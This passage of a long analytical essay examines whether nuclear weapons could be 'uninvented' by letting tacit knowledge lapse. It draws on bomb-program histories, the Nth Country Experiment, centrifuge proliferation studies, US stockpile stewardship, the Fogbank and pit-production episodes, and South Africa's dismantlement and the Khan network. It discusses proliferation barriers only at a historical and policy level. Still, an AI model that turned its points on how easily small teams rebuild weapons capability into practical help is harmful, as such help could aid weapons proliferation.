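Bad management and missing skill are hard to separate, because people learn a craft by making mistakes in front of colleagues, and few will do that if they fear for their positions. But the two explanations lead to different predictions. If Hymans is right, a well-run country with Iraq's purchases and starting skill could have succeeded much sooner. A single program with so many handicaps cannot show which explanation is right, and it is weak evidence for the general claim that black boxes do not reduce the need for tacit knowledge.

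### What the timings cannot show

MacKenzie and Spinardi themselves pointed out the largest weakness in the historical record. Every team except Livermore had to produce its fissile material while it designed the weapon. Building the American plutonium reactors alone employed 45,000 people at its peak. Nobody knows how long the Soviet or British design work would have taken if the plutonium had been available from the start. The programs also differed in urgency, money and equipment. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore ruled out any conclusion of the form "it takes so many years to design a nuclear weapon." For the same reason, the fact that later programs took longer than the Manhattan Project does not show that they had as much to learn.

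They also thought that knowing a bomb was feasible had greatly helped later programs. Until 1945 the German and Soviet governments were not confident enough that a bomb was achievable to spend on the American scale. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a modest research effort into a top priority. Britain's test in 1952 persuaded people in France that a bomb was not only for superpowers, and China's test in 1964 had a similar effect in poorer countries. Later teams also knew which approaches had worked. The Americans had pursued two materials and two designs at once because any of them might fail, whereas the Soviets could safely concentrate on plutonium first. This kind of knowledge would survive almost any pause in weapons development.

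Some of the skill would also survive in other trades. Civilian reactor designers work with many of the same materials and calculations as weapons designers, and specialists in conventional explosives have some of the other knowledge needed. In the 1940s, too, people brought skills from other work to the bomb projects. Khariton had spent the war studying explosives, and a British physicist who made an important suggestion at Los Alamos had previously worked on armor-piercing weapons.

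Most countries that followed the United States moved faster from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb, which uses an atomic bomb to set off a far more powerful explosion. The United States took seven years to get from its first atomic test to its first hydrogen test, while the Soviet Union took four, Britain five, China three and France eight. The weapons designers whom MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were also more confident that explicit knowledge was adequate for this second stage, and the two researchers concluded that tacit knowledge probably matters most for a country's first bomb. But the speed of the later programs is a poor guide to reinvention after a long break, because these countries already had experienced teams and knew that a hydrogen bomb could work, which the Americans had seriously doubted.

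Finally, nobody is known to have tried the easiest route, which is to settle for a crude and unreliable bomb. In all the well-documented programs, the first bomb was meant to lead to a more advanced arsenal. Fissile material was also so expensive that governments had good reason to spend heavily on making sure the first test succeeded. A government or terrorist group that somehow obtained the material might accept a cruder weapon. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that building one would be alarmingly easy. He later put his name to a more cautious analysis, which held that a group would need experts in several fields and that the work would be unlikely to go smoothly without hands-on experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi preferred the later assessment but could not rule out the earlier one. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article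 for the fiftieth anniversary of Hiroshima, they added that South Africa had to some extent taken short cuts of this kind.

### Three newcomers and a design on paper

Livermore itself had tested how far outsiders could get without contact. In the spring of 1964 it asked two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear weapon from unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory called the project the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried about how many countries might follow the first four. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records, after government reviewers removed nearly all the technical content.

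The organizers tried to avoid passing on tacit knowledge, although they did not use the term. The three physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, so that nobody could give them a hint through a facial expression. The physicists chose the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that this was a natural choice for a scientist, but that a government might care more about quick results. The physicists had a final design after about three person-years of work, spread over three years. James Frank, an experienced weapons designer, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang," on the order of the Hiroshima explosion.

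This is the strongest evidence against the idea that designing a basic bomb requires an apprenticeship with people who have already done it. The three had no such contact, yet in a few person-years they produced a design that a reader of MacKenzie and Spinardi might expect only from a large organization. They credited two advantages over the wartime physicists: they knew that a bomb could be built, and they had twenty years of new literature on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors. Both advantages would still exist after a long hiatus. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* (2026) concludes that the limiting factor was access to fissile material, not scientific know-how.

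That conclusion goes further than the experiment, because nobody built the device. The physicists assumed a supporting complex of explosives plants, workshops and test facilities, plus a reactor and processing plants whose annual costs included the salaries of several hundred people. The Soviet and British teams had run into trouble in such facilities. Nautilus also reports that when the three wanted to run a test, they described it in writing, and anonymous bomb designers calculated the result and sent it back. Experienced designers therefore replaced experimental work that an isolated country would have to do itself. Frank also doubted that just any three physicists could have managed it, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

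Frank did not think the success meant that a bomb could be built from documents alone. When he introduced the results to officials, he said that stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people would find it much harder to pass on knowledge and understanding. Defenders of the tacit-knowledge view can fairly reply that they never denied that clever people could produce a plausible design on paper. MacKenzie and Spinardi mentioned reports of undergraduates at Princeton and MIT who had done roughly that. But this reply narrows their claim, because if a few good physicists can recover a basic design from a library, uninvention has to depend on the difficulty of making the weapon and its materials.

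### Small teams and centrifuges

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, challenged the claim on that ground as well. He argued that the basic 1960s gas centrifuge, a spinning machine that separates out the uranium needed for a bomb, is within reach of nearly all states without foreign help or export-controlled materials. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said he had examined 21 programs and spoken to technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, and that the technical barrier had gradually disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s.

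Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, counts 13 out of 20 that managed without outside help in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*. Milan's *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's estimate that a small plant would take "a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians." The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* describes an early study for the American government in which the contractor Union Carbide similarly judged that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build such a plant, though experienced help would make it faster.

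These findings matter because fissile material was by far the most expensive part of the early programs. If many countries independently developed a way to make it with small teams, having to relearn a skill was no great obstacle. Kemp argues that the required technology stayed the same while ordinary industrial ability grew. Work that took rare expertise in 1945 had become routine for engineers and machinists in many countries. In Collins's terms, much of the skill had spread through a whole community, so closing a few weapons laboratories would not eliminate it.

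The political scientist Alexander Montgomery draws a different lesson from the same history in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*. The main example is Abdul Qadeer Khan, who stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European company, and took them to Pakistan. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and they did not explain the designers' choices. Pakistan dropped its own simpler machine to pursue the stolen one. Citing Kemp's figures, Montgomery writes that the resulting design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed a simple machine themselves. Khan later sold the technology to Libya and Iran, and said that both countries lacked the trained people and know-how to use it.

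This is good evidence that documents alone do not convey the skill, although the stolen machine was also more complex. For uninvention, however, the two-year average matters more than the six-year delay, because it shows that people who had no access to the original designers, and who did not try to copy them, reached a usable result quickly. MacKenzie and Spinardi saw no reason in principle why recovering a tacit skill should be easier than acquiring it the first time. With simple centrifuges, it apparently became easier because the surrounding industry had improved.

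Iran had to do this sort of relearning with its centrifuges. According to Carrigan, many of the early machines destroyed themselves, and the engineers eventually traced the fault to a small oversight in how technicians handled the parts. Nobody had told them about it, and they lost a number of machines and probably some weeks finding it. Dennis, who thinks intelligence analysts should pay more attention to tacit knowledge, claims only that a program without it fails more often at first, costs more and takes longer. He calls the lack of it a "show slower" and not a show stopper. Kemp could accept most of that. He told MIT News that states still have to know how to run a research program, and that Libya and possibly Iraq did not.

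Kemp's evidence covers only the enrichment of uranium with basic centrifuges. He accepts that export controls can still hold back high-performance centrifuges, and his survey does not address how hard it is to turn enriched uranium into a weapon. A state with the uranium and a paper design would still have to do the engineering that occupied Khariton's laboratory, though with better tools and probably better-trained people.

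### Skill, materials and interests

MacKenzie and Spinardi proposed deliberately uninventing nuclear weapons by letting the tacit knowledge lapse, keeping control of fissile materials, and changing the interests that lead governments to want the weapons. They did not expect the loss of skill to be enough by itself. They also thought changing governments' interests would take more than persuasion. Inventing a technology involves creating new goals and groups of people with a stake in it, and they thought uninventing one would require similar work in reverse.

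In this scheme, the loss of tacit knowledge would slow rearmament. After a long enough break, even a state with detailed records would need considerable time and effort to rebuild an arsenal, particularly if it also had to produce the fissile material. MacKenzie and Spinardi hoped that in a world of open borders and capable intelligence agencies, other states would detect the attempt before it succeeded. To be useful, the delay would only have to be longer than the time others needed to notice and respond.

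Kemp's work is a serious problem for this hope, because he found that small centrifuge plants are quick to develop and very hard to detect. A two-year delay gives little protection if nobody can tell that work has started. The scheme would then depend more on the skill needed to make the weapon itself, where the evidence is older and the effect of missing tacit knowledge is hardest to measure.

The two sides largely agree about interests. Kemp also wanted governments to pay more attention to why states seek nuclear weapons, including security threats and the desire for status. Several countries in his survey, among them Italy and Sweden, developed centrifuges but never built a bomb. He thought most such states were satisfied with having the option. Their restraint has limited the number of nuclear arsenals, but it has not uninvented anything, because the know-how remains for a later government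 that wants to use it.

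## American weapons laboratories after nuclear testing stopped

The early bomb programs had to acquire know-how, but since 1992 the American laboratories have had to preserve theirs without nuclear testing, which had been their main way of passing it on. MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed laboratory staff between 1989 and 1991, while the United States was still testing weapons. The answers led them to suggest that a state could forget how to make nuclear weapons without deciding to.

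### What the computer codes left out

By the late 1980s weapons designers relied heavily on simulation programs, which they called codes. A typical code had between 100,000 and a million lines. The physics behind the codes was well established, but the people who used them said they did not contain everything a designer needed. One told MacKenzie and Spinardi that you "can't even write down all the relevant equations, much less solve them." Sometimes a code gave the right answer and nobody knew why. By one estimate the codes accounted for at most 95 percent of what happened, and sometimes only half. The laboratories therefore adjusted their codes to fit the results of past tests, and would not use a new code until it could reproduce them. They thought a prediction was pretty good if the explosion came within 25 percent of it.

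Designers used judgment to decide which parts of a code to trust, which approximations were safe, and whether an aging component or a cold day would matter. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook but failed because the subject was "too dynamic." According to *Tacit Knowledge and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, a newcomer with the right background in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. Newcomers learned by working with senior designers, who checked their simulations and their interpretations of test results. Few people had completed this apprenticeship. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty around 1976, while another put the figure at about seventy.

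The weapons factories depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. One weapons expert admitted that the documentation had "never been sufficiently exact to ensure replication," and that plant workers learned to fill in what was missing. When a component was nicked or scratched, the plant sent a report to the designers, who decided whether the damage mattered. Designers at Livermore handled 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each type of weapon.

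These claims about tacit knowledge also supported the case against a test ban, so MacKenzie and Spinardi treated them with caution. But people with other interests had told them much the same. The minority of laboratory staff who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. The computer specialists might have gained by claiming that the codes were sufficient, but none did, and some gave good reasons for thinking they were not.

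This fairly answers the suspicion that the designers were merely lobbying, but they could still have been sincerely mistaken, since they had all learned their trade in the same few laboratories. Most of them had also worked on compact, highly refined weapons with little margin for error. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that heavier, simpler designs have a wider margin, so the testimony is weaker evidence of how much judgment a basic bomb requires.

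### Forgetting by accident

MacKenzie and Spinardi feared that nuclear weapons could be uninvented by accident. The loss of knowledge would show up first in maintenance. Aging weapons need replacement parts, which are never quite identical to the originals, and someone has to decide whether each difference matters. Each year after testing stops, fewer of the people making these decisions have seen a design succeed or fail in a test.

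Invented figures can illustrate how fast the laboratories could lose their designers with test experience. Suppose there are fifty such designers, 5 percent of those remaining leave each year, and nobody can replace them because there are no tests to learn from. After *t* years, 50 × 0.95^*t* are left, which is about 18 after twenty years and 4 after fifty. Real departures would be less regular, since people hired together tend to retire together. If testing continued, the laboratories could keep the number at fifty if two or three trainees finished each year. If training took ten years, about 25 people would be in training at any time.

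The United States had stopped testing once before, in a voluntary moratorium that began in 1958 and lasted three years. Older staff told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the laboratories came to depend on their codes more during the moratorium and to trust them more, especially after some senior people left. One recalled that colleagues began "to lose touch with reality." When testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how aging affected some weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. Thirty years later, laboratory staff said that they now understood the phenomena responsible, but that the weapons of that era had been more forgiving than modern ones.

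The moratorium lasted only three years, so it is weak evidence about how quickly skill decays, but it is better evidence that confidence can grow while knowledge gets worse. A test explosion showed whether a weapon worked, regardless of what anyone thought of its designers, just as a smoking target showed whether a laser worked in Collins's study. Without tests, designers rely much more on each other's opinions. In 1993 Los Alamos brought together 22 leading current and former staff to discuss the laboratory's future. One of them feared that there would be "no shortage of people who are willing to certify untested weapons," especially weapons they had designed themselves. The group also discussed whether a country that could not test should consider giving up its ability to design and certify nuclear weapons, and the record shows no dissent.

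### Stewardship in place of testing

The last American test, named Divider, took place on September 23, 1992. *Bridging Divider* (Grant, 2021) lists it as the country's 1,054th. A congressional moratorium took effect a week later, and the government extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The anthropologist Laura McNamara began fieldwork at Los Alamos in 1997. Her *Representing Time* (2002) describes a nuclear test as the last step in a project that took between six months and five years and involved physicists, engineers, machinists and technicians. Several projects were always under way at once, and newcomers learned the work by joining them. The military also replaced each type of weapon after 15 to 20 years, so there was always another one to design. All of this stopped within a few months in 1992, and half-finished test equipment was left hanging above the Nevada desert.

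In 1995 the Department of Energy adopted a substitute for nuclear testing called science-based stockpile stewardship. The laboratories now use computer simulations, records of past tests, inspections of stored weapons, and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Los Alamos National Laboratory's magazine (2025) describes one kind, the subcritical experiment, which uses nuclear material but does not produce a self-sustaining chain reaction. Scientists carry these out in tunnels 1,000 feet below the Nevada desert. Each year the laboratories must certify that the weapons are safe and would work. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that oversees the laboratories and weapons plants, still relied on certifying them without explosive tests in its *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024).

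Many of the staff expected their knowledge to die with them. In McNamara's *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), which draws on six years at the laboratory, they joke about being relics and dinosaurs. A senior engineer with an office full of souvenirs from twenty years of testing wanted to know how anthropologists "save a dying culture." He doubted that his younger colleagues could carry out a test if the government asked for one.

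McNamara nevertheless judged the weapons programs to be "remarkably healthy" nearly fifteen years after testing stopped. Many of the most experienced people had left, but nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. Congress was considering a new warhead, which the laboratories intended to certify without a test. She thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had defined the problem too narrowly, and that a community's shared identity and belief in its mission help preserve its knowledge.

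Her fieldwork is good evidence that an institution can survive losing its central activity, but much weaker evidence that the designers' judgment survived. The absence of any challenge to the weapons does not show that they would work, and neither does the laboratories' confidence, since they were also confident in 1960.

### Remaking Fogbank

Lost manufacturing knowledge is easier to detect, because the product either meets its specification or doesn't. In 2000 the NNSA started a program to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarine-launched missiles. The work required a classified material known as Fogbank, which the government had last made in the 1980s. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the agency had kept few records of how to make Fogbank. Almost all the staff who knew the process had retired or left. The production buildings at the Y-12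 plant in Tennessee had closed in the 1990s, and only a small pilot plant remained.

The NNSA knew from the beginning that making Fogbank was one of the program's biggest risks. It planned to build a new production plant early, practice in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make. But the new plant, the first manufacturing facility built at Y-12 in thirty years, opened about a year late, partly because the agency and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. Managers diverted money from the pilot plant to other weapons work and left the substitute until late in the program. The NNSA spent $69 million on the Fogbank problems and completed the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

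Los Alamos published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, Los Alamos admitted there that the NNSA had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of Fogbank. Los Alamos also explained that the first new batches were faulty, even after the staff had restored the old process as they understood it, because the modern ingredients were too pure. They lacked an impurity in the original ingredients that turned out to be essential. The people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered.

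This makes Fogbank a more unusual case than a simple loss of tacit knowledge. Even if the NNSA had kept all the original workers, they could not have told anyone about an impurity they had never noticed. A trainee who copied them exactly would still have failed with the purer ingredients. In Moscow and Glasgow, an unrecognized habit could pass from one experimenter to another, but the Fogbank process also depended on an impurity in what the supplier delivered. Keeping the old production line open would have preserved the process only until the supplier improved its product. But once the new team had found the cause, they could write it down, so in this respect they understood the material better than the people who first made it.

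The delay is also a poor measure of how hard the relearning was. The agency had allowed two years of trial production to perfect the process. The new plant opened in about early 2006, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the NNSA said it had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. The relearning therefore took about as long as expected, and much of the delay came from building the new plant. The NNSA also had the pilot plant and a few records to help it, which a country starting again after two generations might not have.

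Supporters of the proposed replacement warhead cited the episode as a reason the government could not keep refurbishing old designs forever. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* replied that the NNSA had only needed to give the problem some emphasis. The successful production supports Nuclear Watch on the main point, though the paper plays down the $69 million and the year's delay.

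GAO also describes a case in which the NNSA avoided relearning anything. The agency was refurbishing the B61 bomb and needed a plastic it no longer made. It tried to develop a better material, which added $11 million to the cost, but could not make one that met the requirements. The military then dropped one requirement, which made the original plastic acceptable, and the agency salvaged some from bombs it was dismantling. Surviving specimens can thus take the place of tacit knowledge for a time if people only need to reuse the parts, although MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that they could not. But the supply is limited, and nobody learns how to make more.

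### Starting to make plutonium pits again

The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado made most American pits, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons, before it closed. Unlike the makers of Fogbank, it left good records. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The knowledge issue* (2026), the head of the laboratory's weapons data division writes that the plant made thousands of pits and documented every process in detail. Los Alamos has taken over the work and now uses those documents to make decisions. If missing records were the main obstacle, production should have restarted fairly smoothly.

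Work to restore the production of plutonium pits has been slow. Gizmodo's *DOGE Guts the People Who Build and Oversee U.S. Nuclear Weapons* called making pits "a bit of a lost art" in 2025 and reported that Los Alamos had made one the year before. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), a think tank that favors a stronger nuclear arsenal, urged the government to move faster toward a working production line at Los Alamos and at a second site in South Carolina.

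Unwritten know-how is only one possible reason for Los Alamos's slow progress in making plutonium pits. Time, reporting during the Biden administration, described cramped, aging buildings that had already absorbed about $5 billion, new lathes and furnaces waiting to be installed, and a nationwide recruiting drive. A laboratory in that position would be slow even with perfect instructions. Los Alamos had also worked with plutonium since the 1940s, so it was not starting from documents alone. By making a single pit, its staff have shown that they can do the job, but not yet that they can do it routinely and in quantity, which also gave the Soviet and British teams much of their trouble.

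### Who is left

The number of people with test experience has probably fallen close to zero. In *Nuke Expert Pool Shrinking*, Brannen quotes an estimate by Thomas D'Agostino, who headed the NNSA from 2007 to 2013, that the number of nuclear scientists with testing experience was in the "mid- to low teens." Brannen reported that all of them would have retired from government in about five years, which would mean before 2020. D'Agostino's estimate is close to the 18 in the illustrative sum, but partly by luck, because the sum counts only designers and its rate of loss is invented.

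There seems to be no public count for 2025 or 2026 of designers with test experience who are still working. A designer who started at 28 and finished ten years' training by the last test, in 1992, would be about 72 in 2026. A few people who were junior staff in 1992 may still be working, but they would have seen only part of the process that the interviewees thought necessary.

Some veterans still give advice, but Ron Cosimi, a retired nuclear test director, told the Los Alamos magazine that in his day the staff were too busy to record what they knew, and that "now a lot of it is gone." Over the past eight years, a team at the laboratory has made more than a hundred recordings of experts, many of them close to retirement, explaining their methods and decisions. Staff also calculated that one person would need about 2,000 years to catalogue the laboratory's collection of old documents. The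 laboratory has since built a search tool called Terrier, which uses language models to index the documents and can now search more than two million of them.

These projects are well suited to capturing what Collins called relational knowledge, which experts could pass on if asked the right question. But the filming started a quarter of a century after the last test, when many of the best people to ask had gone. Terrier can find forgotten reports but cannot recover reasoning that nobody wrote down.

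A Los Alamos physicist estimates that newcomers still need five to ten years to become truly productive in weapons design, almost exactly what MacKenzie and Spinardi heard around 1990. Much better computers have apparently not shortened the apprenticeship, although its content has changed. Some new designers now take a three-year course, which has ten to fifteen students and takes up to twenty hours a week. Either the course now teaches some of what the would-be textbook author could not write down, or it covers only what was always explicit and leaves the rest to experience.

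The laboratory is also designing a new weapon, the W93 warhead for the Navy, which it calls the first in nearly thirty years. The team is recording its decisions as it goes so that the designers of the next weapon will not have to reconstruct them. The project gives younger staff the kind of work that taught their predecessors, but unless the government resumes testing, they cannot check their work with a nuclear explosion. The National Institute for Public Policy wants more experiments so that inexperienced designers can develop judgment, and it wants the country to be able to conduct a full test within two years. The recommendation suits the policy its supporters already prefer, as was true of the designers' position around 1990, but it may still be correct.

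Political decisions can remove experienced people faster than age does. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed a large group of NNSA employees. Rob Plonski, a manager at the agency, wrote that "years of knowledge and experience are being lost," according to the Arms Control Association. The government reversed most of the dismissals within days. They affected federal staff who oversee the work, whereas most designers work for the contractors that run the laboratories. Later that year, Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 48* reports, Congress gave the agency an extra $1 billion to speed up construction, although replacing a designer with ten years' training takes much longer than replacing a building.

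### Know-how that changes with the work

McNamara's fieldwork suggests a broader version of the uninvention hypothesis that fits this mixed record fairly well. MacKenzie and Spinardi had paid most attention to the designers. McNamara treats everyone in the weapons program as one community of practice, a group whose members learn and keep their skills by working together on a shared task. Preparing a test also renewed the links between specialists, none of whom could make the weapon alone. A designer who gets a report about a scratched part, for example, has to know what the machinist can fix and how far to trust the inspector's description.

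If know-how depends on shared work, changing the work can change the know-how without destroying it. In *TRUTH is Generated HERE*, McNamara describes experts who had spent a decade trying to establish new ways of knowing their weapons without testing them. The illustrative sum leaves this out because it represents knowledge as a fixed stock that shrinks whenever somebody retires.

If the whole complex closed, though, the shared work would end too, and the know-how could disappear over the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Something similar happened on a small scale with Fogbank, when production stopped completely and the workers dispersed. In less than twenty years the agency no longer knew how to make the material, even though the surrounding laboratories were still open. Weapons design never stopped completely, and its skills have changed without disappearing.

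The problem with this account is that people who have become very good at simulating weapons could be worse than their predecessors at designing ones that work, and without a test neither they nor their critics can easily find out. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, argues that a state that wants to make disarmament hard to reverse has to take apart the whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs that supports its weapons. Only South Africa has dismantled a nuclear arsenal it built itself.

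## South Africa after it dismantled its nuclear weapons

South Africa built seven nuclear devices, but only five counted as weapons. One was suitable only for an underground test, and the engineers never finished another. The program was small by the standards of the 1940s. André Buys (2011), in *Tracking Nuclear Capable Individuals*, estimated that at its peak the program employed 223 people directly on the weapons, not counting the much larger workforce that enriched the uranium.

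In 1993 Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer, inspected the remains of South Africa's nuclear weapons program for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) traces the program's origins to mining. South Africa produced uranium as a by-product of other minerals and hoped to enrich it before selling it abroad. *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (Barletta and Ellington, 1999) dates the first effort to build an explosive, supposedly for peaceful uses, to March 1971. By 1974 officials had secret plans for a device that engineers could turn into a weapon.

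The armed forces never showed much enthusiasm for nuclear weapons, which were unsuitable for the long war they were fighting beyond the country's northern border. They did not even specify how powerful the explosion should be. The program produced prototypes in 1979 and 1982 but had no usable weapon until 1988 because of a serious safety defect. The delay shows that even a simple design can cause trouble, but Kelley also blames internal conflict and confusion, so it is weak evidence about tacit knowledge.

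In 1985 the government decided to stop building nuclear devices once it had completed seven. Armscor, the state arms manufacturer in charge of the work, then started developing a more advanced weapon at a new site. President F. W. de Klerk's government began shutting down the whole program in 1989. On February 1, 1990, it closed the plant that enriched uranium for the weapons, and according to NTI, an American group that works on nuclear security, de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed later that month. He did not tell parliament about the weapons until March 24, 1993.

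### What the government destroyed and what it kept

In an account quoted by the Nuclear Weapon Archive, David Albright writes that workers began taking the devices apart in July 1990, and that by September 6, 1991 they had removed all the highly enriched uranium, melted it down and sent it back to the Atomic Energy Corporation for storage. In a 2012 talk reported by Connecticut Public (2017), de Klerk said he had wanted to convince the world that South Africa could account for "every milli-milli-milligram." Albright and Andrea Stricker later wrote a book-length history of the program, *Revisiting South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2016).

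The government dismantled the devices but kept the uranium, which is now under international safeguards. The Center for Public Integrity put the stock of weapons-usable material at the Pelindaba research center at nearly a quarter of a ton, while NTI gives about 185 pounds as of 2015. Either amount could save a future government some of the enrichment work, but it could also tempt thieves. The Center for Public Integrity reports that four armed men cut through Pelindaba's fence one night and switched off some of the alarms.

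Buys writes that the government destroyed the program's records along with the hardware. This made the program harder to restart, but it also made it harder for inspectors to verify what had existed. The IAEA sent about a dozen people to measure the uranium and check whether the amounts matched South Africa's account. Kelley examined the weapon designs because he was the only member of the team with the necessary clearance. If there were still designs to examine, either some documents had survived or the designers could reproduce their contents.

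The IAEA's inspectors confirmed that South Africa's declarations were correct, but the agency then lost most of its evidence. The director general had ordered the team to hand in all its records and share nothing with member governments, so there were no copies elsewhere. Over the next decade offices moved and people retired, and by 2004 hardly any of the detailed records could be found. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them the following year. Kelley reconstructed much of the story from memory. The IAEA therefore lost much of what it had learned about verifying disarmament, although nearly all of it had once been explicit knowledge.

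Buys also says that the government dismantled the facilities, but apparently not all of them stopped work. When Kelley visited Circle, the former weapons factory, in 1993, it was making magnets of a size and strength used in enrichment centrifuges. He judged that Somchem, an ammunition plant that had also worked for the program, still had a larger reserve of centrifuge technology than the better-known sites. Eleven years later, the Carnegie Endowment thought questions about the weapons complex would remain until South Africa was completely open about it.

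### Where the staff went

In 2004 Buys tried to find out what had happened to the roughly 400 people who had worked directly on the explosives and weapons. Their former employers' address records were more than a decade out of date, so he used an informal list that former staff had kept. The list had contact details for 255 people, of whom 118 returned his questionnaire.

Defense spending was falling when the program closed, and the employers could not find other posts for everyone. They laid off about 40 percent of the staff. Of those laid off, 63 percent became unemployed or retired, and 71 percent described themselves as very dissatisfied. Staff who joined other firms did much better, with 78 percent earning at least as much as before.

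The survey is useful evidence of how ordinary staff fared, but it cannot show that nobody sold weapons skills abroad. Anyone who had done so would have had good reason to stay off the list or ignore the questionnaire.

Some former staff argued that they deserved extra compensation because the skills they had learned were worthless outside a nuclear weapons program. Only 26 percent of the respondents said they had such skills. This low figure is fairly credible, since a higher one would have helped their case. It suggests that much of the program's know-how was engineering that people could use and maintain in other jobs.

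Buys nevertheless estimated that about 220 of the 400 had knowledge that could help another weapons program. But managers had told people only what they needed for their own work and often gave them cover stories. They told workers at the enrichment plant, for example, that the weapons uranium was for a research reactor. A single defector could therefore reveal only part of the process, and a government that wanted to start again would have to bring together many people who had each known a small part of it.

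The government seems to have relied mainly on controlling trade. A 1993 law requires people who control sensitive goods to register with a national council, and exporters need official permission. The organizations that succeeded the program's employers kept only medical and safety records on former staff, and laid-off weapons staff got the standard package for arms workers. The United States went further in the former Soviet Union. Ritchie describes how it helped set up science centers in Moscow and Kiev and paid for programs to give weapons scientists other work.

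Buys proposed that the IAEA keep an international register of people and organizations with nuclear skills. He recognized that weapons programs could use a leaked register to find recruits.

### Selling to the Khan network

The best-documented sales of South African nuclear skills involved former suppliers to the enrichment program, whom Buys's survey had left out because they were not weapons staff. Gerhard Wisser, a German citizen, ran Krisch Engineering, which had sold commercial equipment to the enrichment plants, and Daniel Geiges was his chief engineer. Johan Meyer had worked for the state enrichment company. In 1980 he started his own firm, which made pipework for the company's plants. Their contracts ended in the mid-1980s, when the plants were finished.

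Gotthard Lerch, a former employee of a German company that Wisser had represented, later brought them work from A. Q. Khan's network. South Africa told the IAEA's board in 2007 that Wisser had acknowledged a conspiracy between Lerch and Khan to supply countries such as Pakistan, according to BASIC's *You rang, Dr Khan?*. Wisser exported equipment to Pakistan in 1994 and 1995, and Meyer's firm then made parts for a centrifuge plant in Libya.

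The scheme collapsed in October 2003, when an American and British intelligence operation led to the search of a Libya-bound ship in an Italian port. Someone in South Africa allegedly received a text message saying "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all." But when police raided an engineering works in Vanderbijlpark in September 2004, they found what the Mail & Guardian (2006) calls the better part of an enrichment plant. They also found trunks full of designs from Khan's laboratory and a videotape of its inner workings, as the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reported.

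In 2007 a court convicted Wisser on seven counts, gave him an eighteen-year suspended sentence, and fined him millions of dollars. Geiges, who was terminally ill, received a thirteen-year suspended sentence. Meyer cooperated and escaped prosecution. The three men were a small part of a network that the IAEA says operated in more than 30 countries.

South Africa largely contributed the ability to manufacture the plant for the Libyan project, since the designs came from Pakistan. The suppliers had learned their trade on plants that used a different enrichment process, so this is good evidence that manufacturing skill can outlive a program and adapt to a related technology. It is much weaker evidence about the skills of bomb designers, because the prosecutions did not concern the sale of those skills. Police seized the equipment before anyone in Libya could run it, so no one tested how well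 it worked.

Kelley suspects a closer link with the weapons program and thinks that Circle's magnet production may have directly benefited the Khan network. Even without that link, the case shows that the usual idea of who has dangerous knowledge is too narrow. Buys thought that 220 weapons specialists were few enough to manage, but the suppliers and support staff probably numbered in the thousands. None of them knew the whole program, but Khan's network did not need people who did.

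### Could South Africa start again?

Neither Buys nor Ritchie estimates how long South Africa would have needed to rebuild its arsenal in the 1990s, or would need now. The original timetable is a poor guide, because the program had to produce its uranium and then spent years with a safety defect.

If the government had decided in 1993 to rebuild its weapons, it would still have had the uranium, most of the people and some of the workshops. It would have had to replace the devices and any lost drawings, and either deceive the inspectors or expel them. South Africa still has the uranium, but somebody who joined the program at 25 in its last year would be about 62 in 2026, and the senior designers would be much older. Some related skills have probably survived in the civilian industry, which includes a nuclear power station and a research reactor. NTI's *South Africa Nuclear Overview* still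 describes the country as a possible exporter of nuclear technology and expertise.

### Unmaking, re-learning and disuse

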